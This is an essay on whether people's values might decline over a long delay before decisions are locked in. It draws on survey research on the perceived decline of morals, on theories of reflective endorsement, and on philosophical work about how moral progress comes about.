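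*Replication of "The Illusion of Moral Decline" by Mastroianni & Gilbert* (Anderson, 2025), a student project, repeated the earlier survey about birth, age 20 and the present with 86 Americans whose answers passed its checks. They rated people today 0.81 points below people in the year they turned 20 and 1.08 points below people in the year they were born, compared with 0.61 and 0.92 in the original. The fall between birth and age 20 was 0.28 points, close to the original 0.31, but with so few participants it was not statistically significant. The replication therefore supports the finding that people believe others have become worse since their own youth, but leaves open whether they see a decline during their own childhood.

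### Are the ratings really flat?

It is well established that people believe morals have declined. The evidence that morals have not declined, which is needed to call this belief an illusion, is weaker. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), which describes a project to change people's beliefs about the past through conversations with AI models limited to text from before 1930, nonetheless calls the illusion of moral decline well established.

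The blogger Scott Alexander disputes this part of the argument in *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?*. One of his objections is that the polls about current morality cover too short a period. One of the American series goes back to the 1960s and three to the 1970s, but the great majority cover roughly 2000 to 2015. Alexander says that people who talk about the good old days rarely mean 2000.

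This is right about the older decades, but the participants in Mastroianni and Gilbert's surveys did claim a recent decline. In one survey of 698 Americans, the average rating was 4.91 for people in 2000, 4.76 for people in 2010 and 4.39 for people in 2020. We can use the polls to test that claim for at least those twenty years.

Alexander also doubts that the polls measure what they should. In the oldest series, the share of people who said they would be afraid to walk alone at night near their home rose only from 34% in the 1960s to 37% recently, while the violent crime rate rose to about two and a half times its earlier level. Many people had moved to safer suburbs, so they felt about as safe as before even though the country had become more dangerous. Alexander adds that violent crime is a poor measure of morality, since a country can hold its crime rate down by imprisoning more people.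 Violent crime has also fallen since 1990, so whether it suggests moral decline or improvement depends on the starting year.

The most serious objection is that the share of Americans who say most people can be trusted fell from about 45% to about 30% over roughly fifty years. Mastroianni and Gilbert count this change as negligible because the survey year explains only 0.8% of the variation in answers. Alexander suspected that this statistic made a large change look small, but wasn't sure.

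A short calculation bears this out. Suppose the share of people who answer yes falls evenly from *a* to *b* over the period, with an average of *p*. Then the proportion of variance that the year explains is

R² = ((a − b)² / 12) / (p(1 − p))

With a fall from 0.45 to 0.30, this gives 0.0019 / 0.234, or 0.8%. The number is small, even though the share of trusting people fell by a third, because people in any one year disagree so much with one another. By the same formula, an R² of 0.3% is compatible with a fall of about nine percentage points on a question that divides people roughly in half.

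But the polls would probably have detected a decline as large as the one people report. If ratings on a seven-point scale had fallen by half a point between 2000 and 2020, the year would have explained between 1% and 4% of the variation, depending on how widely answers were spread. That is at least three times the average Mastroianni and Gilbert found. So, as far as the questions measure kindness and honesty, people exaggerate any decline over those twenty years. A smaller decline could still have occurred, or a larger one before 2000.

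Falling trust also does not prove that people have become less trustworthy. The survey question measures what people believe about strangers, and a person who watches more crime on television may trust strangers less even if strangers behave as well as ever. The polls that show no change have the same problem, because ratings of other people can stay level while behaviour changes.

### Rating people by the standards of the day

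Mastroianni and Gilbert consider a version of this problem themselves. If residents of Los Angeles called the traffic heavy in both 1942 and 2022, that would not show that there were as many cars in 1942. People get used to traffic, and they may get used to bad manners too. Ratings would then stay level during a real decline because each generation expected less than the one before.

Their reply is that most of the questions are about particular acts. This is convincing for a question about letting strangers go first in line, because the words "stranger" and "line" are unlikely to have changed meaning in ten years in just the way needed to hide a loss of kindness. It is less convincing for a question about whether the respondent was treated with respect all day yesterday, because people's idea of respect can change. Even when a question keeps its meaning, the act it describes may become more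 or less common for reasons unrelated to kindness. For example, one question is about how often people have carried a stranger's belongings, such as a suitcase, and people may do this less now because most suitcases have wheels.

There is some direct evidence that everyday standards have loosened. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* describes a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 everyday norms. Where people have come to tolerate more, steady ratings could hide behaviour that their grandparents would have called worse. Ratings could also stay steady despite an improvement if people have come to expect more, as many now do about how others speak of minorities.

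Alexander also offers a rival explanation of why people see decline. In Alexander's view, each generation learns the morality of its childhood, and later generations do worse by that morality because they are no longer trying to follow it. This is the distance model with the judge's values fixed in youth. For example, someone born in America in 1940 may have learned that morality meant going to church and waiting for marriage before having sex. Between 1940 and 2020, church membership fell from 75% to 50%, and premarital sex rose from 20% to 75%. This is a decline by the standards of 1940, and polls about respect for strangers do not refute it.

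Mastroianni has answered part of this. In *Open Thread 283*, a later post, Alexander reports that Mastroianni had already agreed that the research was about kindness and honesty, and had used "morality" because it rolled off the tongue better. Mastroianni also maintains that people who tell pollsters about moral decline usually mean a decline in kindness and honesty. Alexander accepted that the surveys using the words "kind, honest, nice, and good" prove the point for people now alive, but thought the published paper implied a more ambitious claim.

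Alexander kept one objection, which was that people who agree that kindness is good can still disagree about what "kind" means, and so about who is kind. The biblical Abraham fed any guest who came to his door. He also kept slaves, had a child with one of them, and sent the mother and child into the desert when his wife demanded it. A person of Abraham's time would probably have called him kinder than we are, because people then valued hospitality most and thought a man's treatment of his slaves was his own business. Most people today would disagree.

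Alexander thinks the survey about years before birth fits the idea that people judge by their childhood standards better than it fits biased memory. Participants rated people slightly lower for 40 years before their own birth than for 20 years before it, as one would expect if they preferred the values of their childhood. But ratings rose by only 0.08 points over the 40 years before birth, then fell by 0.86 points over a similar period afterwards. If people rated a year lower simply because it was far from their childhood, the two changes should be about the same size. Alexander could answer that people know too little about the decades before their birth to rate them lower, but then ignorance explains as much of the pattern as childhood values do.

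### From people now alive to people not yet born

An impression that morals are declining is weak evidence that they are, because people report it so often. If people reported a decline 95% of the time when there was one and 84% of the time when there wasn't, hearing such a report would raise someone's confidence in a decline from 50% to only 53%. The 84% is borrowed from the share of poll questions on which a majority of Americans reported moral decline. The 95% is a guess, but even 100% would raise that person's confidence to only 54%.

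In the same polls, 59% of Americans said that the treatment of African Americans had improved, and 50% said the same of gay people. Evidently, people who complain about morals in general can still see improvement in particular areas. A reasoned warning that later generations will care less about a specific thing may therefore deserve more weight than a general feeling that values are slipping.

The perception of moral decline probably makes the argument against delay sound more convincing than it is. Mastroianni and Gilbert had another 319 Americans rate people in general, and particular age groups, as they were in 2005 and in 2020. Participants who saw more decline overall also tended to rate individuals as having got worse, and the young adults of 2020 as worse than the old people of 2005. The researchers inferred that people attribute the decline they perceive partly to generational replacement.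 People who already believe that each generation is worse than the last need little persuading that those in charge after a long delay will be worse than those in charge now.

These ratings also didn't separate generation from age. To measure the effect of replacement, the researchers compared participants' ratings of people aged 20 to 35 in 2020 with their ratings of people aged 80 to 95 in 2005. Anyone who thinks people become kinder with age would report a difference, even if they thought every generation equally good at the same age. Comparing today's twenty-year-olds with today's leaders likewise partly compares youth with age, since the twenty-year-olds will be over sixty by 2070.

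A generation that grows up during a long delay will grow up with things that nobody now alive had as a child. In *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, Protzko and Schooler gave 1,500 Americans a list of 24 technologies and social changes and asked which were corrupting the young. Of the participants, 73% chose social media, but only 5% chose radio and 2% chose novels, both of which had alarmed earlier generations. People were 56% more likely to pick something if they had not grown up with it. Participants read in the question that children appeared to be in decline, which must have encouraged them to find causes, and Protzko and Schooler make no claim about whether any of the 24 does harm. The result is still a reason to distrust alarm about a future childhood when the alarm comes mainly from its being unfamiliar.

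None of the studies asked people to predict the morals of a generation not yet born. Because people have no memories of the future, biased memory could distort such predictions only if people imagined a decline in the past and then expected it to continue. How often people do this is unknown.

The studies also leave out most of what matters to the argument about delay. Mastroianni and Gilbert deliberately excluded questions about matters whose moral importance had changed over time or divided the population, such as church attendance. This gave them a standard that nearly everyone shares, but it also removed the matters on which values drift between generations. People in 2070 might be as kind to strangers in a queue and as honest with their neighbours as people are today, and still care much less about what happens to people on the other side of the world.

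## Judging later values by what earlier people would accept on reflection

Suppose people in 2070 really do care much less than we do about what happens on the other side of the world. To call this a decline, we need a standard other than our own dislike of it. One candidate is endorsement on reflection, the approval a person would give after learning the relevant facts and thinking the matter through. By this standard, a change in values is a decline if the people who held the earlier values would still reject the later ones after such reflection.

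Carlsmith wanted to ask whether the ancient Greeks, on reflection, would be glad that they did not make us more like themselves, rather than whether we are glad of our own values. If the Greeks would be glad, then steering us would have been a mistake by their own standards.

### Taking Aristotle through the procedure

In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), the philosopher David Lewis gave a rough, general version of this test, in which something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He then asked which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. Both questions arise as soon as anyone applies the test to a real case, such as Carlsmith's example of Aristotle and slavery.

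We first have to choose whose values to start from. Aristotle is convenient because he wrote down his reasons. But a large part of the population of Athens were slaves, who would have approved of abolition with little reflection. Anyone who starts from "the Greeks" has to decide how to count the slaves' views.

Next, we supply information. In the *Politics*, Aristotle argues that some people are slaves by nature, because they can follow reasoning but cannot deliberate for themselves, and so do better with a master. This is largely a factual claim, and it is false. We could introduce Aristotle to Epictetus, a slave who became one of the best-known philosophers of the Roman Empire, and then to as many other freed people as it took to convince him. We may not include "slavery is wrong" among the facts, since that would assume our conclusion before he starts to reflect.

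Aristotle then needs plenty of time to think, without anyone flattering or threatening him. He already accepts that slavery is unjust where it rests only on force, and that a natural slave benefits from being enslaved. If he now believes that hardly anyone is a slave by nature, he must give up either his support for slavery or those principles. He might still defend slavery because philosophers need leisure and somebody has to weave the cloth. But he also wrote that masters would need no slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves, and we can show him that machines now weave cloth.

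Finally, nobody can check what Aristotle would accept on reflection, so others have to judge it. Carlsmith describes the traditional answer as being that Aristotle would come to agree with us. Hanson doubts that reason had much to do with how values have changed, and expects our values to horrify the Greeks even on reflection. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates the horror.

People who guess what the dead would accept on reflection will be tempted to make the dead agree with them. One safeguard is to look for a modern value that Aristotle would still reject. He thought that citizens of the best city should not be craftsmen or traders, because virtue needs leisure. Even if he learned everything there is to know about modern work, he might still think that people who live for their careers have misunderstood what life is for. So, on reflection, he could approve of the abolition of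 slavery but object to the working week.

### How present values can fail the test

The blog post *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) describes what it calls naive relativism, the view that an act is wrong for you if and only if you disapprove of it. This view leads to a circular standard under which your current moral views are always right for you, so you cannot improve and have no reason to reflect.

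The reflection test avoids this because what people value can differ from what they would value on reflection. Someone might not care how farmers treat chickens, but would care after learning what chickens feel and spending a week in a crowded shed. If this person's grandchildren care about chickens, their values are better by the grandparent's own standard. In the distance model, the judge now measures distance from their own reflective values, and a later generation's values can be closer to those than the judge's current values are.

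Reflection still starts from the judge's present values, though. If people who start with different values reach different conclusions on reflection, each will approve of successors whose values move towards those conclusions, and the test is again partly circular.

### Cleaning a watch or tasting ice cream

Many philosophers have defended idealised desires, mostly as an account of what is good for a person. On such accounts, what is good for you is what you would want if you were properly informed. David Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) lists Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt, John Rawls and several others as defenders, and traces the approach to John Stuart Mill's idea that the best judge of two options is someone fully acquainted with both.

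David Enoch objected in 2005 that philosophers who think informed desires make things good can't explain why being informed should matter. Cleaning a watch before relying on it makes sense because the watch could be wrong about the time. If the watch's reading determined the time, cleaning it would be pointless. Similarly, if desires make things good, there seems to be no reason to improve the desires first. If we improve them to get closer to the right answer, then something other than our desires must make that answer right.

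Sobel replies that information shows people what they are choosing. A careful tester who wants to know which ice cream someone likes best will vary the order and have them clear their palate between flavours. The tester can do this without assuming that there is a right flavour independent of the person's tastes. Enoch defended the objection again in his reply to Sobel, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, though he had accepted from the start that it has less force against philosophers who openly propose to revise our ordinary idea of value.

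The dispute over what reflection does affects what a verdict of decline means. If there is a moral truth and reflection corrects errors in people's view of it, the earlier generation's verdict is evidence of that truth, and careful people in 2070 ought to reach the same one. If reflection shows only what the earlier generation would want once they knew the options, careful people in 2070 who want something else have made no mistake, and the change may be an improvement by their own standard.

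Sobel's defence is also easier to accept for ice cream, careers and marriages than for how much a stranger's suffering matters. A person can learn exactly what that suffering is like and still not know how much to care about it.

### Would careful people end up agreeing?

Whether different people's values would converge after reflection is an important empirical question. Andy Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls non-convergence a recurring problem for theories like David Lewis's.

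In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill make the main recent case against expecting moral views to converge. They compare moral thinkers today to people who have each walked ten metres from the same spot. The walkers must still be near each other, but this is no reason to expect them to be close after a hundred miles. Much of our present agreement also concerns health, wealth and freedom, which are useful for almost any purpose. People may disagree more once they have plenty of these and must decide what to use them for.

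Reflection can pull two people towards the same answer and still leave them further apart than they began. Suppose they start one unit apart, and each round of reflection moves each of them one unit in a random direction. After 100 rounds they will typically be √201, or about 14, units apart. If each round also takes both of them a tenth of the way towards the same answer, the gap settles at about 3.2 units, which is still wider than at the start. They meet only if the random movement also dies away, perhaps because they run out of arguments that are new to them.

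Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that reflection would lead people to the same values unless there is a moral truth for them to find. If there is one, they expect most people to find it strange, so people might learn it and still decline to act on it. If there isn't, they think people would face too many open choices to make them all the same way. Even two people who both want only to maximise happiness would have to agree on what happiness is and which kinds of brain or machine produce it most efficiently.

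Their argument, however, is about whether most people would come to aim at almost exactly the best possible future, which is a very demanding kind of agreement. To judge whether values have declined since 2026, people need only agree that one set of values is better than another. That is much easier, because people can agree on it even if they have quite different ideas of the best possible future.

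### How to reflect

People can also disagree because they use different methods of reflection. Forethought points to several choices that anyone reflecting has to make, such as how much weight to give intuitions relative to simple principles, and how far from their original views they are willing to go. People can't settle these choices by reflecting in the best way, because they disagree about which way is best.

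It is especially hard to say how much experience of the later values a judge should have. Someone from a village who wants to judge city life should presumably try it. After a weekend they will have noticed little but the noise. After twenty years they may love the city, but only because they have become a city person, and a city person who spent twenty years in the village might come to love the village. Harman's reservist had the same problem, since army service would have produced the values that made it look worthwhile. A judge needs enough experience to understand the later values, but not so much that they adopt them. Nobody has shown how much experience that is, or that there is always an amount that meets both conditions.

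Explaining later values to earlier people may not be enough to find out what they would accept on reflection. Forethought gives the example of trying to convince a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE that online privacy matters. The priest might agree after a long enough education, but would probably be a very different person by then. The same applies to us and the concerns of the distant future. If the people of 2070 explained their values to us for an hour and we still objected, our objection would not show what we would think on reflection.

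### Condemning everyone, including oneself tomorrow

In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith explores an argument that makes failure to converge look disastrous. It begins with Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile. If a future kept everything humans care about except their dislike of boredom, it might consist of one superb experience repeated forever, and Yudkowsky thinks such a future would be worth almost nothing.

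The danger is supposed to be greatest when a very powerful agent pushes its values as far as they will go. Carlsmith quotes Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a track for many stops and then split. Utilitarians and religious believers both approve of giving to charity, but Alexander suggests that with unlimited power, the utilitarians might fill the universe with rats on heroin, while the believers might spend all their time singing praise in giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

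Yudkowsky fears that an AI with slightly wrong values would be little better than a "paperclipper", which turns everything into paperclips. But the same reasoning applies to humans. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss, which would seem to make them paperclippers by Yudkowsky's standard. Everyone's values differ a little, so by this reasoning each person must conclude that the future is not safe with anyone else. A person's own values can also change slightly after reading a book, falling in love or feeling ill, so each person can trust only their present self. Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion, and says that Yudkowsky doesn't either.

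If the fragility of value means that waiting fifty years could be ruinous, then waiting until tomorrow could be just as ruinous, and so could leaving the decision to anyone else now alive. People who use this argument against delay need to explain why it rules out leaving the decision to their grandchildren but not to their neighbours.

One possible reply is that small differences in values usually don't matter so much. Suppose Anna gets 51 points from each unit of resources spent on music and 49 from each unit spent on gardens, while Ben's scores are the other way round. If Ben controls 100 units and spends them all on gardens, Anna still gets 4,900 points out of a possible 5,100, or 96%. The result changes if Anna thinks music is worthless without listeners, and her score is the amount of music multiplied by the number of listeners. She would split the resources evenly between music and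 listeners and score 2,500. If Ben cares only about music and spends everything on it, she scores nothing.

So a small difference in weights may lose little value, even though dropping one essential ingredient can lose all of it. Katja Grace, whom Carlsmith cites, points out that a face without a nose looks very wrong, but systems that learn to generate faces don't usually leave out the nose. The sum about Anna and Ben, though, covers only two options. With billions, Ben's favourite might be something Anna had never thought of and would hate.

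Another response is to deny that any single agent will get to push its values to the limit. Carlsmith points out that people have never had identical values and have lived together partly by making sure that nobody has unchecked power. A commenter adds that if people with different values were dangerous merely by existing, ordinary population growth should be bad for each of us, which seems false. Forethought suggests that groups could also divide the future, with one shaping the Milky Way as it wants and another taking the remaining galaxies. Such bargains are only possible between people who are alive at the same time, although earlier generations can leave behind institutions that share out power. Carlsmith also acknowledges that a balance of power helps only if someone with decent values holds some of that power.

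### One age that makes the values of the rest

The people who apply the reflection test might also gain the power to enforce it. C. S. Lewis worried about such power in his 1943 book *The Abolition of Man*, which Carlsmith discusses at length. Lewis imagines an age that has thrown off its ancestors' influence and can use eugenics and scientific education to make its descendants whatever it pleases. He calls the few people in control the conditioners. They may leave later generations wonderful machines, but they will already have decided how those generations will want to use the machines.

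C. S. Lewis faults the conditioners partly for what they believe. Teachers have always tried to shape the young, but earlier teachers thought they were bound by the morality they passed on. Lewis compares them to old birds teaching young ones to fly. The conditioners recognise no such morality, and he says they treat people as a poultry-keeper treats chickens, for purposes the chickens know nothing about. Long reflection would not obviously answer this complaint, because a generation could think for centuries about what it wanted and then impose it on everyone else.

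Carlsmith thinks C. S. Lewis is too quick to call things tyranny. Suppose you can create either Alice, who wants only paperclips, or Bob, who loves joy, and you choose Bob. You have not changed Alice's mind against her will, since she never existed. Bob is as free as anyone else to think and choose, even if you predicted his choices. Carlsmith admits that this does not remove every worry about shaping future people.

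Some shaping is also unavoidable. A parent who teaches a small child to share can't first find out whether the child would endorse sharing on reflection, because the child doesn't yet have settled values to reflect with. Carlsmith thinks adults are partly unformed too. If so, there may sometimes be no definite answer about what even one person today would accept on reflection, let alone whether different people would agree.

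In the dispute about delay, C. S. Lewis's worry applies whichever generation is in charge. We might be the dominant age if AI makes lock-in possible soon, and our successors might be if that happens in 2070. The worry is a reason to prevent lock-in, or to spread the power to bring it about, but not to hurry so that the conditioners are people like us.

### Generations replace each other without reflecting

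In *Effects of anti-aging research on the long-term future* (2020), Matthew Barnett doubted that putting new generations in charge reliably idealises anyone's values. A respondent argued that young people can examine their elders' views with less attachment, and that an idealised version of himself might have to accept their conclusions. Barnett thought reason and reflection played a smaller part in moral change than this argument implies.

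In the same discussion, Stefan Schubert quoted an analysis of public opinion on eight questions. On all but gay marriage and the legalisation of marijuana, demographic shifts explained more of the movement in opinion than people changing their minds did. On average, the demographic effect was about twice as large. This supports Barnett, because someone who never held the old view has not weighed it against the new one as a convert has.

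Still, a process that involves little reflection can produce values that earlier people would accept on reflection. Today's decision-makers have not finished reflecting either. Suppose their values are *r* units from the ones they would hold on reflection, and a delay moves values another *d* units in a random direction. Later decision-makers' values will then typically be √(r² + d²) units from the ones today's decision-makers would hold on reflection. The distance grows only from 3 to about 3.2 if *r* is 3 and *d* is 1, but from 1 to about 3.2 if *r* is 1 and *d* is 3. By this measure, a given amount of drift does more harm when people's values are already close to the ones they would hold on reflection.

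If the leaders of both generations would reflect before locking anything in, and would converge, delay would not lead to worse values. Opponents of delay who rely on this test must therefore argue that today's leaders already hold values close to those they would accept on reflection, that they are more likely than later leaders to reflect first, or that the two generations would still disagree after reflection. In the last case, the later generation could equally object to our values by the standard of its own reflection.

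### What someone can try today

Nobody can carry out the whole procedure, but we can do parts of it. Many people who once opposed gay marriage now support it, and we can ask them what changed their minds. If they talk about things they learned, or about a gay son or colleague they came to know, that is some evidence that others who opposed it would accept the change on reflection. It is weaker evidence if they say only that everyone around them had changed. We should also talk to people who went from supporting gay marriage to opposing it, since each group can describe both views from experience.

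It also helps to vary how people reflect and check which verdicts stay the same. Someone can consider a predicted value after reading its best defenders, after talking to people who already live by it, and again a year later. A verdict deserves little weight if it depends on the order in which someone read the arguments.

Whether we would accept people in 2070 caring less about the other side of the world depends on the circumstances. If they worry less because nobody there is poor or in danger any more, most of us would accept the change once we heard the reason, and what they ultimately value may not have changed. If they know that people there are starving and feel no concern, those who donate to famine relief abroad today would probably still object however long they thought about it. But many people today believe that charity begins at home, some after careful thought, and by their standard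 values might have improved.

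## Judging later values by how the change came about

The reasons people give for changing their minds about gay marriage can also serve as a separate test. A process standard judges a change in values by what actually caused it, not by the content of the new values or what anyone would think of them under ideal conditions. Arguments, evidence and wider experience count in favour of a change, while deception, coercion, copying high-status people and the loss of information count against it.

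Suppose two towns give up cockfighting. In one, a vet explains what the spurs do to the birds, and people argue about it for a year. In the other, the richest landowner takes up cricket, and everyone who wants to be like him follows. Both towns now have the same value, but only the first got it in a way that gives us any reason to trust it. The second town was imitating the landowner, so it would probably return to cockfighting if his grandson did.

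A rough way to tell good causes of value change from bad ones is to ask whether the same influence would have worked if the facts had been different. If the birds had come out of their fights unhurt, an honest vet would have had no injuries to report, but the landowner's example would have worked just as well.

Dai worries that moral change is mostly a product of virtue signalling. This worry is about the process, so one can hold it without a view about which values the signalling will produce. Our own values can also fail when judged by how they came about, since plenty of people today hold a moral view because their friends do.

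### Moral powers and good luck

Most recent work on types of moral progress starts from a theory of this kind. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell (2018) hold that a change is moral progress in the full sense only if people use their moral powers or those powers improve, so an improvement that comes about by luck doesn't qualify. Moral powers include moral reasoning, moral motivation, the virtues and the ability to follow moral norms.

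Sauer, Blunden and colleagues (2021), in *Moral progress*, call Buchanan and Powell's conception of moral progress narrow. On a broad conception, any morally desirable change is moral progress. If a tyrant dies of cancer, that is moral progress on the broad conception but not on Buchanan and Powell's. The fall in Europe's murder rate since about 1450 is a similar case. Buchanan and Powell think it happened largely because states got better at keeping the peace, not because people became less inclined to kill each other.

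The narrow conception is useful for judging later generations because it separates their values from their circumstances. People in 2070 could be safer and healthier than we are without having better values. But we can't use it alone to determine which changes are for the better. We know the tyrant's death is good news before we ask how it came about, and Buchanan and Powell accept that a lucky change can be an improvement from a moral point of view.

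Values can also get worse by chance. If an epidemic killed mostly the people who stayed to nurse the sick, the survivors might be more selfish on average, even though nobody had reasoned badly or deceived anyone. Lock-in would still make the survivors' values permanent. In the dispute about delay, the causes of a change matter mainly as evidence of whether values have improved.

Michael Brownstein and Daniel Kelly, in a review also titled *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, find Buchanan and Powell's theory "overly intellectualized". They see no reason to count a social change as moral progress only if it stems from explicit moral reasoning. They argue that the successes of British abolitionism and the human rights movement may look sudden, but both depended on norms and institutions that had built up over thousands of generations. Their view seems right about most people's values. A woman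 who returns a lost wallet because her parents always did so has probably never reasoned about it, but that doesn't make her any less honest.

Brownstein and Kelly also think the theory leaves out ties to family, friends and neighbours. Markets and nation-states may have helped people care about strangers, but there is growing evidence that they have also weakened the communities where close relationships thrived. The same causes could therefore improve some values and damage others.

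### An account that expects correction

Buchanan and Powell refuse to measure progress by how well people comply with a fixed list of norms. People have often been wrong about morality, and we have no reason to think we have escaped the causes of their mistakes. The argument holds whether or not there are moral facts. If there are, it would be astonishing for us to know them all already. If the right norms are instead those that an ideal reasoning process would produce, we can only guess at them, because our own reasoning is less than ideal.

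Buchanan and Powell therefore recognise several kinds of moral progress, such as better compliance with valid norms, better motives, and an end to condemning harmless things. They treat the list, and every item on it, as open to revision. Critics may complain that this is too vague to be useful. Buchanan and Powell reply that measuring progress against an ideal society leads to a dilemma, which they take from the philosopher Gerald Gaus. If we choose an ideal close to our own society, we will probably build our own blind spots into it. If we choose a very different one, we know too little about it to be sure that it would be good for the people living there.

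They describe conditions that make moral judgements more reliable, rather than an ideal. People need good factual information, including about what happens when everyone follows a norm. They also need to hear from those who disagree, to know how norms have changed before, and to have some protection against predictable biases.

Great inequality is one source of bias. Buchanan and Powell retell a story from Alexis de Tocqueville about a French aristocrat, evidently a loving grandmother, who wrote her daughter an affectionate letter. In the same letter she mentioned that the authorities had punished a tax protest by her neighbours, breaking its leader on the wheel and hanging thirteen others. She called it a fine example to people who might throw stones in their governors' gardens. Discrimination can also keep evidence against it from appearing. If a society keeps women out of schools, few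 women can show what they could have learned, and the belief that they can't learn seems to fit everyone's experience. So a society may have to remove some injustice before its members can recognise the rest.

Both sides of the dispute about delay can investigate these conditions. A delay under a free press, in which poor people can answer back, is more likely to improve moral judgement than one that a government enforces with censorship. If commercial persuasion keeps getting more effective during the delay, that is a reason to expect moral judgement to decline. Either side can make these forecasts without knowing what people in 2070 will value.

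### Do values spread because they are true?

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, a change in values is progress when it brings people closer to those truths, and a good process is one that tracks them, roughly as a thermometer tracks temperature. This standard doesn't come from anybody's present values, but realism doesn't provide a way to check whether a process meets it.

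Michael Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, describes how societies have moved towards liberalism on slavery, torture, war, votes for women and much else. By liberalism he means a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects the dignity of the individual and opposes gratuitous violence and coercion. In Europe the murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Huemer argues that this shift can't be a random walk, because the changes fit together, have gone the same way for centuries and have reached nearly every society.

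The proposed explanation is that reformers are slightly less biased than their contemporaries, so they notice some of their society's moral errors. They also tend to be reflective and intelligent, which tends to give them influence. Their views spread, and the next reformers build on them. John Locke defended toleration between religions but refused it to atheists. Once toleration of all believers was normal, others could argue for extending it to atheists. Huemer concludes that slavery's injustice explains its abolition, even though the injustice did not physically act on anything. If moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, and slavery is unjust, we could have predicted that people would come to recognize the injustice and abolish slavery.

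If this mechanism works and keeps working, people in 2070 should on average have better values than we do, and the premise that later values would be worse is probably false. But the mechanism works only if influential dissenters are right more often than wrong, and many educated reformers in the early twentieth century supported eugenics. Convergence is also weaker evidence of truth than it looks. Steep hierarchies followed farming almost everywhere it spread, so an observer in 1000 BCE could have used the same reasoning to conclude that hierarchy was correct.

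### Safety, self-interest and empathy

A debunking argument tries to undermine a belief by showing that its cause has nothing to do with whether it is true. In *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, Nathan Cofnas (2019) applies one to the spread of liberal values. He argues that these values spread mainly because of self-interest and empathy, and that we can explain how both worked without assuming that any moral truths exist.

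In this account, bands of hunter-gatherers joined together against would-be tyrants because nobody likes being bullied. Farming supported large populations and armies, which brought rulers back, and hierarchical states destroyed or absorbed their neighbours. Most people still disliked being exploited, and they demanded better treatment whenever they had enough power to get it. As states grew richer and better at suppressing violence, people had less to fear from each other. They became more sensitive to cruelty because they saw less of it, and empathy spread more easily.

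Violence can fall without a moral discovery. Cofnas cites a study of skeletons from the Americas before Columbus, in which 13.4% of hunter-gatherers but only 2.7% of city dwellers showed signs of violent injury. City dwellers had governments to keep order, and it seems unlikely that they had also discovered that killing is wrong. The murder rate in the United States has roughly halved since the 1990s, but Americans already thought murder was wrong before it fell.

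Cofnas also points to the way revolutions spread. The American revolutionaries demanded equality for themselves but not for their slaves, which is puzzling if they had recognised a moral truth about equality. Huemer has a fair answer, since his theory predicts that reformers will see only part of the truth, as Locke did. But self-interest predicts the same behaviour, and it predicts more exactly whom the revolutionaries would leave out.

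A realist can reply that empathy is one way we detect moral truth. Cofnas answers that natural selection gave us empathy because it helped our ancestors care for relatives and trade favours, so the realist has to explain why it should also track moral facts. This is a serious difficulty for the realist, but it doesn't make empathy a bad cause of moral change. Someone who feels for a prisoner has usually noticed that the prisoner is suffering, a plain fact that an indifferent person may miss. Empathy misleads us mostly about how much each person's suffering matters, because we feel more for people who are nearby or look like us.

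Marcus Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, accepts the debunking argument against moral facts that are independent of what anyone wants. But he replies that if moral truths are about what serves people's own ends in the long run, as some philosophers in the tradition of Thomas Hobbes think, then self-interest is a way of finding them. Oppressed people rebel, which makes oppression bad for the oppressors too, so liberal values eventually suit both. This reply depends on the oppressed being able to cause trouble, which chickens can't do and people might not be able to do if their government used AI for policing.

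Jeroen Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, questions whether the convergence needs a single explanation. Movements against slavery, racism and the exclusion of women borrowed each other's arguments, and societies influenced each other by example, negotiation and force. Countries negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights after a war that had shocked many of them, rather than each arriving at it separately. Hopster thinks reasoning also played a part, because people dislike treating like cases differently. A dog lover who eats factory-farmed meat, for example, may feel obliged to find a relevant difference between the animals or change one of their views. Such reasoning doesn't require moral facts, and it can just as well make people less inclusive, since the dog lover can restore consistency by caring less about the dog.

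Debunking removes one reason to expect later values to be better, but gives no reason to expect them to be worse. It does suggest what could make them worse. Buchanan and Powell themselves think that hostility to outsiders develops when people sense threats such as disease or a struggle for resources, and fades when life is secure. Brownstein and Kelly infer that climate change could be a disaster for moral progress. If they are right, people's values in 2070 will depend largely on how safe they feel.

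### Sixteen possible causes of modern values

To find out which causes mattered most, Hanson collected sixteen possible causes of the change in values over the last few centuries. In *Why Modernist Value Changes?*, he reports how people ranked them in online polls, with the most important cause scored at 100. Ten are "pushes", which only loosen people's hold on old values. The other six are "pulls", which also suggest what the new values should be.

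| Cause | What happened | Poll weight |
|---|---|---|
| **Pushes** | | |
| Atheism | People doubted the supernatural beliefs bound up with old values | 100 |
| Rationality | People trusted reasoning more as a way to choose values | 85 |
| Fashion | Elites visibly changed their values and others kept up | 44 |
| Generality | Old norms seemed to suit only the conditions they came from | 43 |
| Innovation | New technology and business methods made people expect new values too | 39 |
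| Reliability | Authorities that had been wrong about facts lost trust about values | 37 |
| Variety | People met foreign and historical cultures | 24 |
| Ugliness | People traced old values to motives such as pride or prejudice | 10 |
| Alignment | Authorities seemed to favour values that served their own class | 8 |
| Origins | People learned how accidental the sources of old values were | 4 |
| **Pulls** | | |
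| Adaptiveness | Old values seemed worse at helping societies win | 82 |
| Suffering | Old values seemed to cause more suffering | 25 |
| Psychology | New theories of the mind counted against strict enforcement | 18 |
| Happiness | Old values seemed worse at making people happy | 16 |
| Honesty | Old values seemed less honest about people's feelings | 0 |
| Authenticity | Old values seemed at odds with natural inclinations | 0 |

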